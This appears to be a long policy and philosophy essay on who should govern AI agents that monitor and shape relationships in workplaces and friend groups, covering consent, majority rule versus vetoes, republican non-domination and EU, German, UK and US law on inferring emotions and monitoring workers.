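Aggregation protects people less well when the group is small. Suppose a dashboard shows a team's average mood on a scale from 1 to 5, and hides any group of fewer than five. A team of six averages 3.5, for a total of 21. Tom goes on leave, the other five scores stay the same, and the average rises to 3.8, for a total of 19. The manager can work out that Tom's score was 2, even though the dashboard followed its rule about group size. Designers can make this harder, for example by adding random noise or publishing averages less often, but that makes the figures for a team of six less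 useful.

One participant in the Amellio study also thought that anonymous, aggregated data wasn't enough to protect people's privacy. Granger recommends combining behavioural data, surveys and comments to better predict who will perform well or leave. Such predictions may be valuable to an employer, but it's hard to see how an employer could predict which individuals will leave from aggregates alone.

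Aggregating data also doesn't stop interventions from affecting people who never agreed to the analysis. A system that finds low morale in Ruth's team might move the team's meetings or tell its manager to be more cheerful without identifying anyone, and every member would feel the effects. This isn't much of an objection when data about a large department lead only to a staffing decision, because employers already make such decisions without individual consent. The objection is serious when the system acts on particular relationships, which requires singling people out.

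Prior notice is valuable because it lets people adjust what they say, object, or look for another job, but it isn't consent. Bosworth's reply to Meta's staff was a clear notice, and they knew that the software was recording them and that they couldn't opt out.

For some processing, people only need to be told that it happens. A firm that scans email attachments for viruses doesn't have to let Ruth refuse, because an exception for her would put everyone's computers at risk and the scan draws no conclusions about her. An agent that comments on how she treats Tom is much more intrusive, and it could usually leave her out without endangering anybody. If her employer still won't let her refuse, it shouldn't call her signature consent. It should tell her that the agent is a condition of the job and justify that condition to her on grounds other than consent.

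## Who should decide which interventions are allowed?

Even if Ruth's employer admits that the agent is a condition of the job, somebody still has to decide what the agent may do. Hamada and Kanai think a group's members should decide which kinds of analysis and intervention are allowed. They don't describe a procedure, so it is unclear whether the members should vote, negotiate or each hold a veto.

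It is also unclear who counts as a member, since a change to Ruth's feed also affects her brother Mark. People outside a group can have a stake too. Hamada and Kanai warn that these systems could harm the public interest even if both users and administrators benefit. Suppose the nurses on a ward all agree to have an agent soften the criticism in their chat. The ward might become a nicer place to work, but patients could suffer if the agent made a warning about a drug error sound like a suggestion.

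### Seven candidates

At least seven parties could claim a say:

| | What they know | What they may gain | To whom they answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Each affected person** | What the intervention is like for them, and what the software missed | Help, or relief from interference | Mostly themselves |
| **The group's majority** | The group's habits, history and jokes | An easier life, perhaps at a minority's expense | Each other, informally |
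| **Employer or administrator** | What the work requires, and complaints from across the organisation | Output, engagement, fewer disputes | Owners or senior managers |
| **Developer** | What the system can do and how it fails | Sales and data | Customers and investors |
| **Platform** | How millions of users behave | Users' time, advertising, a better reputation | Shareholders and regulators |
| **Outside experts** | Evidence about what helps and harms people | Fees, funding, standing | Their profession and whoever hired them |
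| **The state** | Harms that recur across many groups | Public support, or control over what people say | Voters and courts, in a democracy |

Ruth knows best what it is like to get private messages about her tone. But if she alone could switch the agent off, she might remove a protection that Tom needs. The majority can tell an insult from a running joke, but sometimes the majority is mistreating someone. Four colleagues who are freezing out a fifth would readily vote for an agent that tells him to be less negative.

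An employer can see patterns that a team can't, such as repeated complaints from people who have left, but it also benefits from a quiet team, whether or not the team is happy. A developer knows the most about its system's failures but has a commercial reason not to disclose them. A researcher can tell Ruth's team whether tone prompts reduce hostility, but won't have to work with them.

The state can protect people whom everyone else has overlooked, including the patients on the ward. But a government that decides what counts as a healthy conversation could use that power against its critics.

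### Four votes to one

Suppose that Bea wants the agent in the five friends' group chat to post a weekly note on how each of them seems to be feeling, so that they can look after each other. Bea, Joan, Ruth and Tom would each get a benefit of 2 from this. Samir would lose 6, because he has been having hospital scans and the note would draw attention to his bad weeks. The total is

(4 × 2) − 6 = 2.

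So the total is positive and the proposal passes by four votes to one, but Samir bears the whole loss. Nobody can measure benefits this precisely, but the numbers make the problem easier to see.

The vote would go the same way if Samir lost 60, because counting votes ignores how much each person has at stake. Adding up benefits takes this into account, but it still lets the group sacrifice Samir if enough people gain a little. If 100 friends each gained 0.1, their gains would add up to 10, more than his loss of 6.

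Majority rule is easier to defend when different people lose each time. If the friends adopt five measures like this one, and each leaves a different person 6 worse off, everyone gains 8 from four of the measures, loses 6 from the other and ends up 2 ahead. If Samir loses all five times, he ends up 30 behind, while the others are each 10 ahead. The same people are often ill, blunt or working in a second language from one measure to the next, so an agent that judges how people communicate will tend to put them in the minority again and again.

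If each friend had a veto, Samir could protect himself completely, but he would have to object openly, and the others would lose benefits worth 8. He could also block a measure that harmed him by only 0.1, or withhold his consent until the others offered him something.

**Protected interests.** The friends could instead agree never to vote on certain matters, such as whether the agent may reveal or guess at someone's health. Samir then wouldn't have to object to anything, and the others could still share their own news. The list of protected matters would be hard to write, because a short one may leave out something that matters enormously to one person, and one that covers every possible annoyance would in effect give everyone a veto.

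**Compensation.** Each of the four could do Samir a favour that leaves them 1.6 worse off and him 1.6 better off, such as taking his turn to organise an evening out. He would receive 6.4 in total, and each of the five friends would end up 0.4 ahead. This works only if the others do the favours and Samir is willing to trade. He may feel that no number of favours makes up for having his health discussed every week. At work, another danger is that an employer will buy privacy from the people who most need the money.

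These protections suit different kinds of loss. Compensation makes sense for inconveniences, such as a meeting at an awkward hour. Health, religion, sexuality and the freedom to complain are better treated as protected interests. A veto is most appropriate when an intervention singles out one person or one relationship, because few others then have much at stake. Groups can reasonably decide other matters by majority vote, such as how often the agent may post.

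### Power that nobody uses

Suppose Ruth's employer gives the agent the power to hold back messages but is considerate enough never to use it. Nobody has interfered with Ruth, yet some philosophers think she is less free than before.

The best known of them, Philip Pettit, begins *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's image of a free choice as a set of open doors, then adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Even if he leaves them all open, people can go through only because he lets them. Pettit calls this *domination*, which means being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. In the *republican* tradition, which he traces to ancient Rome, freedom is the absence of domination. The doorkeeper can also control an option without blocking it, by attaching a penalty to it or misleading people about it. An employer who could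 quietly mark Ruth down for bluntness would have this kind of power over her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry illustrates the idea with slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were just the absence of interference, a slave could become freer by learning to read his master's moods and please him. Republicans reply that he would be better off but no freer. Employment isn't slavery, but by the same reasoning, employees who write relentlessly cheerful messages so that an agent will leave them alone will experience fewer interventions without becoming freer.

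Republicans therefore want to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character, so an ethics course for Ruth's managers wouldn't satisfy them. They disagree about what would. On the procedural view, power is acceptable if effective rules that everyone knows about control it. On the democratic view, the people subject to the power must control it themselves. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice. If she asks for them tonight, Bob can refuse without dominating her, because he is following her instructions. An employer who published and kept to a clear rule about which messages the agent may hold back would satisfy the procedural view, but the democratic view would also require that the staff could change the rule.

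Neither view guarantees people much freedom to do as they like. The encyclopedia describes a community that regulates its members' lives down to the tiniest detail, using only rules that everyone knows. Nobody there has arbitrary power, but few of us would want to live there. A team could restrict itself in the same way by voting for 40 rules about tone.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) agree in Part III of *Algorithms and Autonomy* that domination makes people unfree. Their example is a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission, which he gives. But they think freedom also requires autonomy, and they call the combination of non-domination and autonomy *ecological non-domination*. Someone who grew up in a closed religious community may have the money to leave and nobody to stop her, but have had little chance to develop values of her own.

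Members can also lose autonomy to a system they control. Rubel and colleagues discuss Uber drivers who chased the "platinum" tier of a bonus scheme, including one who gave 94 rides in about three days. If Ruth's team voted to have an agent award badges unpredictably for supportive messages, nobody would be dominating them, but they might still send each other praise they didn't mean.

Other philosophers think non-domination is too demanding. In *Lecture I* of a book on how AI shapes relationships (also published in a journal as *Governing the Algorithmic City*, 2025), Lazar (2024) argues that removing every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable. In a group of five friends, any four could gang up on the fifth, and only banning friendship would remove that possibility. Lazar instead considers how likely people are to suffer wrongful interference, whether they relate to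 each other as equals, and whether they jointly shape the terms on which they live. By these standards, an unused power to hold back Ruth's messages is less worrying if the employer is very unlikely to misuse it. It could still be objectionable because it puts the employer above her and gives her no say.

### The employer as a government

In the lectures *When the Market Was “Left”* and *Private Government*, Anderson applies the republican argument to work. She considers most American workplaces governments because some people there give orders and can punish others for disobeying. A government is *private* to the people it governs if it treats its orders as none of their business. Something can be private to some people but not others, as when a club shares its accounts only with members. If Ruth's managers can change the agent's settings without telling her or listening to her objections,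 the agent is part of a private government, even if committees approved it.

Employers used this power to improve their workers' lives long before AI. In the early twentieth century, Ford's Sociological Department inspected workers' homes unannounced. To qualify for the company's wage of $5 a day, workers had to keep their homes clean, eat a diet that Ford considered healthy, abstain from drinking and refuse to take in lodgers. More recently, Penn State University threatened to charge employees $100 a month if they didn't complete a health survey that asked about their sexual conduct and pregnancy plans.

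Anderson accepts that firms need managers. Some New England factories once relied on independent contractors, each of whom made one part of a product and sold it to the next. The contractors hoarded information, wore out the machinery and coordinated badly. A manager with open-ended authority can move people to new tasks without renegotiating every contract. That is a good reason to let Ruth's employer decide who works on the next release, but not to give it authority over her friendship with Tom. Anderson similarly argues that efficiency doesn't explain employers' power over what staff do off duty.

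The usual reply is that workers who dislike an employer's rules can leave. Anderson compares this to arguing that Mussolini wasn't a dictator because Italians could emigrate. The economist Tyler Cowen has a better version, which Cetty sets out and criticises in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*. Cowen thinks firms have a financial reason to give people freedom at work, because it lets them attract staff for lower pay. If he is right, a firm with an irritating agent will have to raise wages or lose people, and competition will protect Ruth even if she has no vote.

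Cetty answers that changing jobs takes time and money even where there are plenty of employers, so a firm can treat people worse without losing all of them. Cetty cites a survey of 11,505 people in which 18.1% were working under a non-compete agreement, which restricts them from joining a rival firm. More than 30% of people with such agreements had learned about them only after accepting the job. Cetty's paper belongs to a project that assumes workers and employers have unequal bargaining power, so it isn't a neutral survey of the debate. But Cowen agrees that leaving is very costly for most workers, and blames government policies such as those that tie health insurance to employment.

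Quitting is also a clumsy way to object to one intervention, because Ruth would have to give up her salary and colleagues to escape a few messages about her jokes. If every firm in her industry used a similar agent, changing jobs within it would only change which firm's agent read what she writes. As Anderson puts it, "Consent to an option within a set cannot justify the option set itself."

An employer might instead say that it has a duty of care. If several colleagues are bullying Tom, the employer can't wait for them to vote to stop. This duty limits what a team may decide, but it doesn't entitle the employer to use whatever means it likes. A hotel's duty to protect its guests from fire is a reason to install smoke alarms, not cameras in the bedrooms. Lazar accepts that someone may sometimes need unaccountable power to deal with a grave and urgent threat, but he thinks such emergencies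 should be rare. Ruth's employer could act immediately to protect Tom and explain itself to the staff afterwards, but it would need a different justification for tracking everyone's mood all year.

Anderson considers four ways to protect people from those who govern them: making it easier to leave, binding the governors to rules, giving people basic rights, and giving them a voice in decisions. She thinks that nothing can replace a voice, because rights set only a minimum and workers can adapt rules to their own workplace. In a survey she cites, 85% of US workers wanted management and workers to run firms jointly. But she also notes that bargaining in worker-run firms seems to be costly when the workers' interests differ, and Samir's friends would face the same difficulty. (Works councils, which give employees a formal say in some countries, come up in the next section.)

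### Who authorised the platform?

Platforms can govern relationships more directly than most employers can, because users interact through the platforms' software. In Meta's virtual world Horizon, every user's avatar has a personal boundary that stops other avatars from getting close enough to grope it, so Meta doesn't have to rely on users obeying a rule.

Lazar isn't against this kind of power. Users cause much of what goes wrong online, so a platform that never intervened would leave weaker users at the mercy of stronger ones. But he thinks good results aren't enough to justify governing people. The justification also depends on how those in charge use their power and what right they have to it.

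The personal boundary serves a good purpose, and Meta could add a fair appeals process, but neither gives Meta the right to govern. Lazar says the same about Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. He thinks that its decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it lacks authority because Facebook created it unilaterally. In his view, the community subject to the power has to grant authority through democratic procedures. The defence of Click-Gap described earlier, that everyone affected could reasonably endorse it, wouldn't satisfy him, because people can find a policy reasonable without having authorised anyone to impose it.

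Lazar argues that authorisation matters even when the decisions are good, because people disagree deeply about right and wrong, and someone who settles these disagreements for everyone without their authorisation fails to treat them as equals. Authorisation also has a practical advantage given the error rates described earlier, because it changes who can complain about mistakes. If Ruth's team chose an agent knowing that it would sometimes misread jokes, she has less of a complaint when it misreads hers, provided that the people running it took reasonable care.

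Lazar also points out that laws have two useful features almost by accident. Lawmakers have to publish a law for people to follow it, and people can break it, sometimes in protest. Software can work without either feature. A platform can re-rank a feed without telling anyone, and a Roblox player can't protest by posting the original wording of a message that the system has rewritten. A platform that wants users to be able to challenge its rules must build in a way for them to do so.

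It is hard to see how Facebook could get the authority that Lazar has in mind. Its users live under many governments, and authors and readers may want opposite things from the feed. A parliament could authorise rules for its own country, but if Ruth and Mark lived in different countries, their conversation might come under two conflicting sets of rules. Lazar offers only a general framework, which is much easier to apply to a team of 12 than to Facebook.

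### Whose idea of wellbeing?

A team could authorise an agent to improve its members' wellbeing without agreeing on what wellbeing is. Hamada and Kanai mention an account by the psychologists Ryff and Keyes with six components: autonomy, mastery of one's environment, personal growth, positive relations with others, purpose in life, and self-acceptance. An agent that persuaded Ruth to stop arguing with Tom might improve her relations with others but reduce her autonomy, and somebody would have to decide which mattered more. Other measures cover how people feel from day to day or how satisfied they are with their lives. If Ruth is proud of an exhausting project, she could score badly on day-to-day feelings but well on life satisfaction.

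Hamada and Kanai report that extraverts tend to score higher on several aspects of wellbeing. A developer who used this finding as a guide might build an agent that treats every quiet person as a problem to solve.

Hamada and Kanai also say that communities perceive wellbeing differently and that designers should respect this, but they don't go into detail. The study they cite proposes that differences in wellbeing scores could be explained by cultural response bias, where people from different cultures may answer the same questions differently. Two equally contented teams in different countries could therefore get different scores, and an agent might intervene in the one that didn't need it.

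Cultures can also differ in what they value. Ford required its workers to adopt American cultural norms and not to spend too much on relatives abroad. For an immigrant, supporting those relatives may have been an important part of living well. But a culture's majority shouldn't decide for all its members, since people disagree within cultures too. Samir's objection to the weekly note would be just as strong if everyone else from his home town liked the idea.

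Most employees can't tell whether a detector is accurate, so they have a reason to defer to experts on that question. In Lazar's summary, the philosopher Joseph Raz defends the authority of law by arguing that people have reason to obey if this reliably improves on judging for themselves. By the same reasoning, Ruth should probably defer to a statistician about how often a detector flags harmless messages. But a statistician has no special knowledge of whether a calmer team is worth having fewer arguments. Members who lack expertise therefore need someone independent to explain the evidence, and should then cast their own votes.

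People who disagree about wellbeing can still agree on particular things to prevent. Ruth's team may never settle whether arguing is healthy, but everyone might support an agent that warns them before they book a meeting that falls at midnight for a colleague abroad.

For an agent in Ruth's team, it would make sense to divide the decision. The law and the firm's own rules could exclude some matters from any vote. The employer would decide what the work requires and remain responsible for safety, and the developer would have to disclose error rates for an outsider to check. Within those limits, the staff would choose the interventions, and anyone the agent singled out could refuse. If they couldn't agree, the agent should do less, because Ruth and Tom can still talk without its help.

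## What does the law forbid or require?

As of December 2026, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have no laws specifically about AI that manages people's relationships. Ruth's employer has to follow laws on AI, data protection and labour relations, which lawmakers wrote mainly for other problems. Whether its agent is legal can depend on where Ruth works and on whether the agent analyses her words or her voice.

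### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, nobody may sell or use AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces or education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers employers as well as vendors. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

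Article 5 doesn't mention how the software infers emotions. But the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) limit the ban to inferences from *biometric data*, meaning data about people's bodies or physical behaviour. Freshfields lists facial expressions, posture and typing style as examples, and adds that the ban also covers inferring people's intentions. On the Commission's reading, the ban works like this:

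| What the employer's software does | Banned? |
| --- | --- |
| Detects anger in call-centre workers' voices | Yes |
| Infers mood from how someone types | Yes |
| Infers mood from what someone writes | No |
| Detects anger in customers' voices | No, because the ban protects workers and students |
| Detects a pilot's fatigue | No, because fatigue isn't an emotion |
| Looks for burnout in workers' faces or voices | Yes, even if the aim is wellbeing |

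The last row is the most important one for wellbeing AI. The Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly, so they don't cover general monitoring of stress. An employer therefore can't justify using a camera to detect unhappy staff by saying that the aim is to help them.

An agent that reads Ruth's chats and concludes that she is angry seems to fall outside the ban. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists inferring emotions from written text as a permitted practice. However, the example in Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) is about judging the style or tone of an article, which is less personal than working out how Ruth feels about Tom. The guidelines also aren't binding, so a court could hold that the plain words of Article 5 cover chats, although the Act's definition of an emotion recognition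 system refers to biometric data, which supports the Commission's reading.

An agent in a meeting could fall inside or outside the ban, depending on the data it uses. Reading a transcript is text analysis, but noticing that Ruth's voice is rising uses biometric data. A headset that only registers the words "thank you", as Burger King says its own does, would probably be legal in the EU, but one that rated the warmth of a cashier's voice probably wouldn't be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* considers it unclear whether the ban covers a tool whose main job is something else, such as a meeting transcriber that can also infer emotions.

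### High-risk systems and data protection

The AI Act allows some other systems but calls them *high-risk* and attaches duties to them. At work, these include systems meant to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour, allocate tasks based on their personal traits, or decide on promotions and dismissals. An agent probably couldn't coach Ruth on her tone without evaluating her behaviour. Its developer couldn't rely on the exemption for minor preparatory tasks if the agent profiles individuals.

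*Article 26* requires employers that use a high-risk system to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay the law's most consequential change. The delay doesn't affect the ban on inferring emotions, which was already in force.

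Until then, the main limit on reading chats is the General Data Protection Regulation. Employers can rarely rely on employees' consent, because of the unequal power described earlier, so they usually claim a *legitimate interest*. This requires a genuine purpose, a need for the data, and a judgement that the employees' interests don't outweigh the employer's. If an agent could improve people's manners by checking only the drafts they submit, an employer would struggle to show that it needs to read every message. The employer must also tell staff what it collects and why, and assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high. Ruth can object, and her employer then has to stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

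### Stricter rules for gig workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive applies to companies that organise people's work through automated systems, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, and it protects self-employed workers as well as employees. These companies may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whether the data come from a face, a voice or a written message. They also may not process data about private conversations, including those between workers, or use data to predict whether someone will join a union.

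The directive has no exception for workers who consent, so a delivery app couldn't offer its couriers an automated mood coach even if they wanted one. It also requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact each other and forbids them to monitor it. If Ruth were a courier, she could complain about the app to Tom there without an agent telling her to be more positive.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so a courier's protection may depend on whether their government met that deadline. The directive doesn't bind ordinary office employers.

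### German works councils

In Germany, Ruth's employer may need the agreement of a *works council* as well as a lawful reason. Employees can elect a council in workplaces with at least five permanent staff. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of *co-determination* over technical devices for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, so the employer can't introduce them without its agreement.

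Germany's Federal Labour Court interprets this right broadly, so it covers any device that can monitor people, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. An agent that reads messages and comments on their tone clearly qualifies. If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can ask a court to stop an employer who goes ahead alone. It can also bring in an outside AI expert at the employer's expense, so its members don't have to rely on the vendor's claims about error rates.

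Co-determination gives employees the kind of voice that Anderson wants, but it has limits. Many small firms have no council because nobody organised an election. A council also decides for everyone, so it could accept an agent that Ruth dislikes. And the right to co-determination depends on what the employer can find out. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a council's attempt to block the use of ChatGPT through employees' own accounts, partly because the employer had no access to the data. An employer might be able to make a similar argument about a private coach if it really had no access to the coach's records, but it would have much more control over a coach that it installed and configured.

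### What the law lets Ruth learn about her feed

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires social networks to explain in their terms the main criteria that determine what users see, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling.

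On such a feed, the platform can't use what it knows about Ruth to decide how much of her brother Mark she sees. But it could still rank angry posts lower for everybody, since that requires no profile of her. If the platform explains that it favours "positive interactions", she still won't learn from this that she has missed most of what Mark wrote in March.

As an author, Mark has a separate right to be told, with reasons, if a platform demotes his post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules. If the platform merely ranks warm posts above cold ones, it can argue that he hasn't broken any rule and that it owes him no explanation. The specific notice imagined earlier, about hiding a brother's angry posts, therefore goes further than the Act requires.

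Small companies don't have to explain how they rank feeds, and the rules don't cover private group chats. The United States has no comparable federal law on feed ranking.

### Notice in Maine, a wider ban in California

Maine's employer surveillance law, LD 61, took effect on 29 July 2026. It covers monitoring through electronic devices or systems, but not security cameras or the tracking of company vehicles, according to Bernstein Shur's *Maine enacts law to protect workers from employer surveillance*. The Maine State Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026) describes the main duties. Employers must tell staff about monitoring before it starts, repeat this in writing every year, and tell job applicants during the interview process. Employees can refuse to install monitoring apps on their own devices, and employers generally can't make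 audio or video recordings in employees' homes.

According to the Maine legislature's summary, employers must give notice that they monitor people but don't have to disclose what their software infers about them. Fisher Phillips' *Maine sets new restrictions on workplace monitoring and surveillance* lists fines of $100 to $500 per violation and notes that employees can't sue. New York, Connecticut and Delaware also have monitoring laws, which mostly require notice.

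California considered a much more detailed notice law, *AB 1898* (bill text at GovBuddy, 2026). It would have required employers to give 90 days' notice of an AI tool and explain its purpose, data and analysis, and who could see the results. The Assembly's appropriations committee held the bill in May, and it passed neither house.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a different bill, AB 1883, on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the final text, which bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state". The definition of such tools includes any that collect employees' communications, so the ban isn't limited to biometric data, whereas the Commission reads the EU's ban as covering only such data. Employers can still use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", and some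 defence and aircraft work is exempt.

Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, interviewed Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health provider Kaiser Permanente and might benefit from the new law. She has struggled with software that scores her empathy, because her voice is hoarse. Whether the law covers her case may depend on whether an empathy score counts as an inference about how she feels or just about how she sounds.

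Starting on 1 July 2027, another new California law, SB 947, will restrict what employers can do with an agent's conclusions. Employers won't be able to discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated system, and a person will have to corroborate any decision that relies mainly on one, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Illinois restricts the use of voiceprints and facial geometry, which wouldn't affect an agent that only reads text.

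### Talking about pay and conditions

The main federal protection comes from the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It gives most private-sector employees, whether or not they have a union, the right to discuss pay and conditions and to act together over them. It doesn't cover supervisors, farm workers or government staff.

Suppose Ruth writes to her colleagues, "They'll never replace the two people who left. We should all refuse to cover for them." If an AI agent tells her to be more constructive, her employer may be interfering with a discussion that the law protects. The employer can be responsible even if the agent doesn't detect that the discussion is protected.

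In 2022, the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, argued in a memo that electronic monitoring could deter employees from acting together, Ogletree Deakins explains. She wanted the board to presume that sufficiently intrusive monitoring was illegal unless the employer could justify it, a presumption that Venable's *Acting NLRB GC Cowen Rescinds Multiple Abruzzo-Era Memos* (2025) also mentions. Her successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025 (NLRB, *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*).

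The memo was a prosecutor's opinion and never became a rule, so its withdrawal leaves the 1935 Act unchanged. Employers still can't spy on staff who are organising or punish them for it. But Ruth would now have to show that this particular agent interfered with her rights, and she couldn't rely much on a general presumption about monitoring.

### The UK's guidance

The UK has no single law on AI at work (Olimid, Georgescu and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic governance at work*). Employers there must follow data-protection law, which still resembles the EU's. In October 2023, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on how this law applies to monitoring workers, including contractors and volunteers.

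The guidance tells employers to identify a lawful reason for monitoring, explain it to workers, and choose the least intrusive way to achieve their aim. They must assess the risks before doing anything likely to put workers' rights at high risk, and should consult workers or their representatives unless there is a good reason not to. Secret monitoring is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime.

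The guidance isn't binding, but the law it's based on is. British workers have no equivalent of the EU's ban on inferring emotions or of German co-determination, so Ruth's employer can ask for her views about an agent, disagree, and install it anyway.

### One tone coach in three places

Suppose Ruth's firm has offices in Munich, Maine and a US state with no monitoring law. It wants an agent to read all three offices' chats and privately send people messages such as "Your reply to Tom may come across as hostile."

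| | Germany | Maine | State with no monitoring law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **May it judge tone from text?** | Probably, if the firm can justify the data collection | Yes, after notice | Yes |
| **May it infer anger from voices?** | No, outside the medical and safety exceptions | Probably, after notice | Probably, subject to rules on recording |
| **What must staff know in advance?** | What data it collects, why, and on what legal basis | That the firm monitors them | Nothing under a state monitoring law |
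| **Who can block it?** | The works council, if there is one, or the data-protection authority | Nobody, if the firm gives notice | Nobody in advance |
| **Can Ruth refuse?** | She can object, but the firm may override her | Only on her own devices | Not without risking her job |

In Munich, the works council could agree to the coach on condition that managers never see its messages and that it stays out of channels where people discuss pay. In Maine, the firm could meet its duty with a line in an annual letter. In the third state, federal labour law and discrimination law still apply. Ruth might have a claim if the coach discouraged her from discussing staffing, or if her manager used its comments to penalise her for a communication style related to a disability. But she could usually bring the claim only after the harm, and might not know that the coach was involved.

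The coach could face more legal risk in California, whose ban starts in January. "You seem angry" is an inference about Ruth's emotional state. "Tom may find this hurtful" is arguably a prediction about Tom's, and he is an employee too. "This message calls Tom an idiot" would be less risky for the firm, because it describes the words and lets Ruth judge their effect. No court has yet ruled on which comments the ban covers, but a careful developer would have the agent comment on language rather than feelings.

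### Do the rules protect too little?

In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center calls the new Californian laws a breakthrough and describes employers' use of monitoring until now as "the wild west". Merchant adds that the laws are among the few such protections in the country.

The EU's gap for text is difficult to defend on principle. According to *Recital 44* in the Act's preamble, the EU banned emotion inference at work partly because of the imbalance of power between employers and workers and the intrusiveness of the technology. Both reasons also apply to an agent that reads a year of Ruth's messages, which probably reveal more about her than a webcam does. Li and colleagues found that language models often mislabelled the emotions of people who wrote social-media posts, so the argument that text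 is easier to interpret than a face is a weak basis for treating the two so differently.

Enforcement is another weakness. Maine's maximum fine for failing to notify 200 employees is $500 if the state counts one violation and $100,000 if it counts 200. Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance* (2026) makes a similar point about California's maximum of $500 per violation.

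California's legislators also narrowed AB 1883 before passing it. Earlier versions, which CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) preserves, would have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to draw conclusions about workers' religious beliefs, disabilities or protected activities. They would also have let employees sue. The final law gives enforcement to the state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors, although one clause still mentions employees recovering penalties.

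### Or do they block useful help?

Business groups think the rules already go too far. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, Xinhua reports. The California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that AB 1883 severely restrains tools for safety and for monitoring productivity. This seems overstated, because the final law permits both kinds of tool as long as they don't infer emotions or collect data from people's nervous systems.

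The objection to sweeping notice rules is stronger. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 partly because it would have required notices for "even the most innocuous tools", according to Ogletree Deakins' *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025). AB 1898 had a more serious flaw, because employers couldn't have used a tool until the affected workers had signed and returned their notices. The signature was only meant to confirm that a worker had received and understood the notice, but anyone who refused to sign could have delayed the tool for everyone. The delay might have affected captions for a deaf colleague like Joan, since the bill defined surveillance tools broadly enough to cover software that records what people say.

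The bill's supporters also had a good argument. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1898 (Schultz)* (2026) warned that workers are "increasingly left in the dark" about how automated systems monitor and manage them. A bill that kept the detailed notice but didn't require waiting for signatures would have dealt with most of this problem without unintentionally giving anyone a veto.

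Bans on inferring emotions could also stop software from helping people in distress. If Samir wrote something at work that sounded suicidal, most of his colleagues would want somebody to notice. California's safety wording probably allows software to detect such a message, but the law doesn't define safety, so an employer might claim that tracking everyone's stress is a safety measure too. The EU avoids that problem by reading its exceptions narrowly, but this also bans some biometric tools that might detect burnout early. Neither approach bans software that scans managers' messages for threats and repeated insults, because it can identify these without inferring how anyone feels.

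Robert Hurley, who studies trust in organisations at Fordham University, told Human Resources Director that some monitoring is necessary because employers who rely entirely on goodwill leave staff exposed to misconduct. He thinks leaders should explain the monitoring face to face and ideally involve employees in designing the system. Works councils in Germany can insist on this, but employees in Maine are entitled only to written notice.

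## How can group members keep control?

Where the law entitles employees only to a notice, Ruth's team relies on the agent's settings and the employer's promises for control. The team needs these controls at different stages, from before the agent is introduced until after it is removed.

### Deciding whether to adopt it

A team can judge an agent better from examples of what it would do than from a description of its purpose. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) tested software that lets Discord communities use such examples to design their own bots. A member proposes a behaviour in ordinary language. The software then generates imaginary conversations and shows how the bot would respond to each. Members discuss the responses, edit the instructions, and deploy the bot once the proposal has three upvotes.

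In five days, 31 people from six communities made 137 proposals and deployed 69 tasks. One group of friends got a bot that answers angry messages in the voice of an old cowboy calming his horse, which may suit them better than anything a vendor would have written. Members of another group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting bot" after seeing its replies dismiss people's feelings.

Requiring upvotes from a share of the people the bot affects would be fairer than requiring three upvotes in every server. Three is a majority in a server of five people, but one student club's server had 429 members, only six of whom took part, so three people could decide what the bot did to everyone else.

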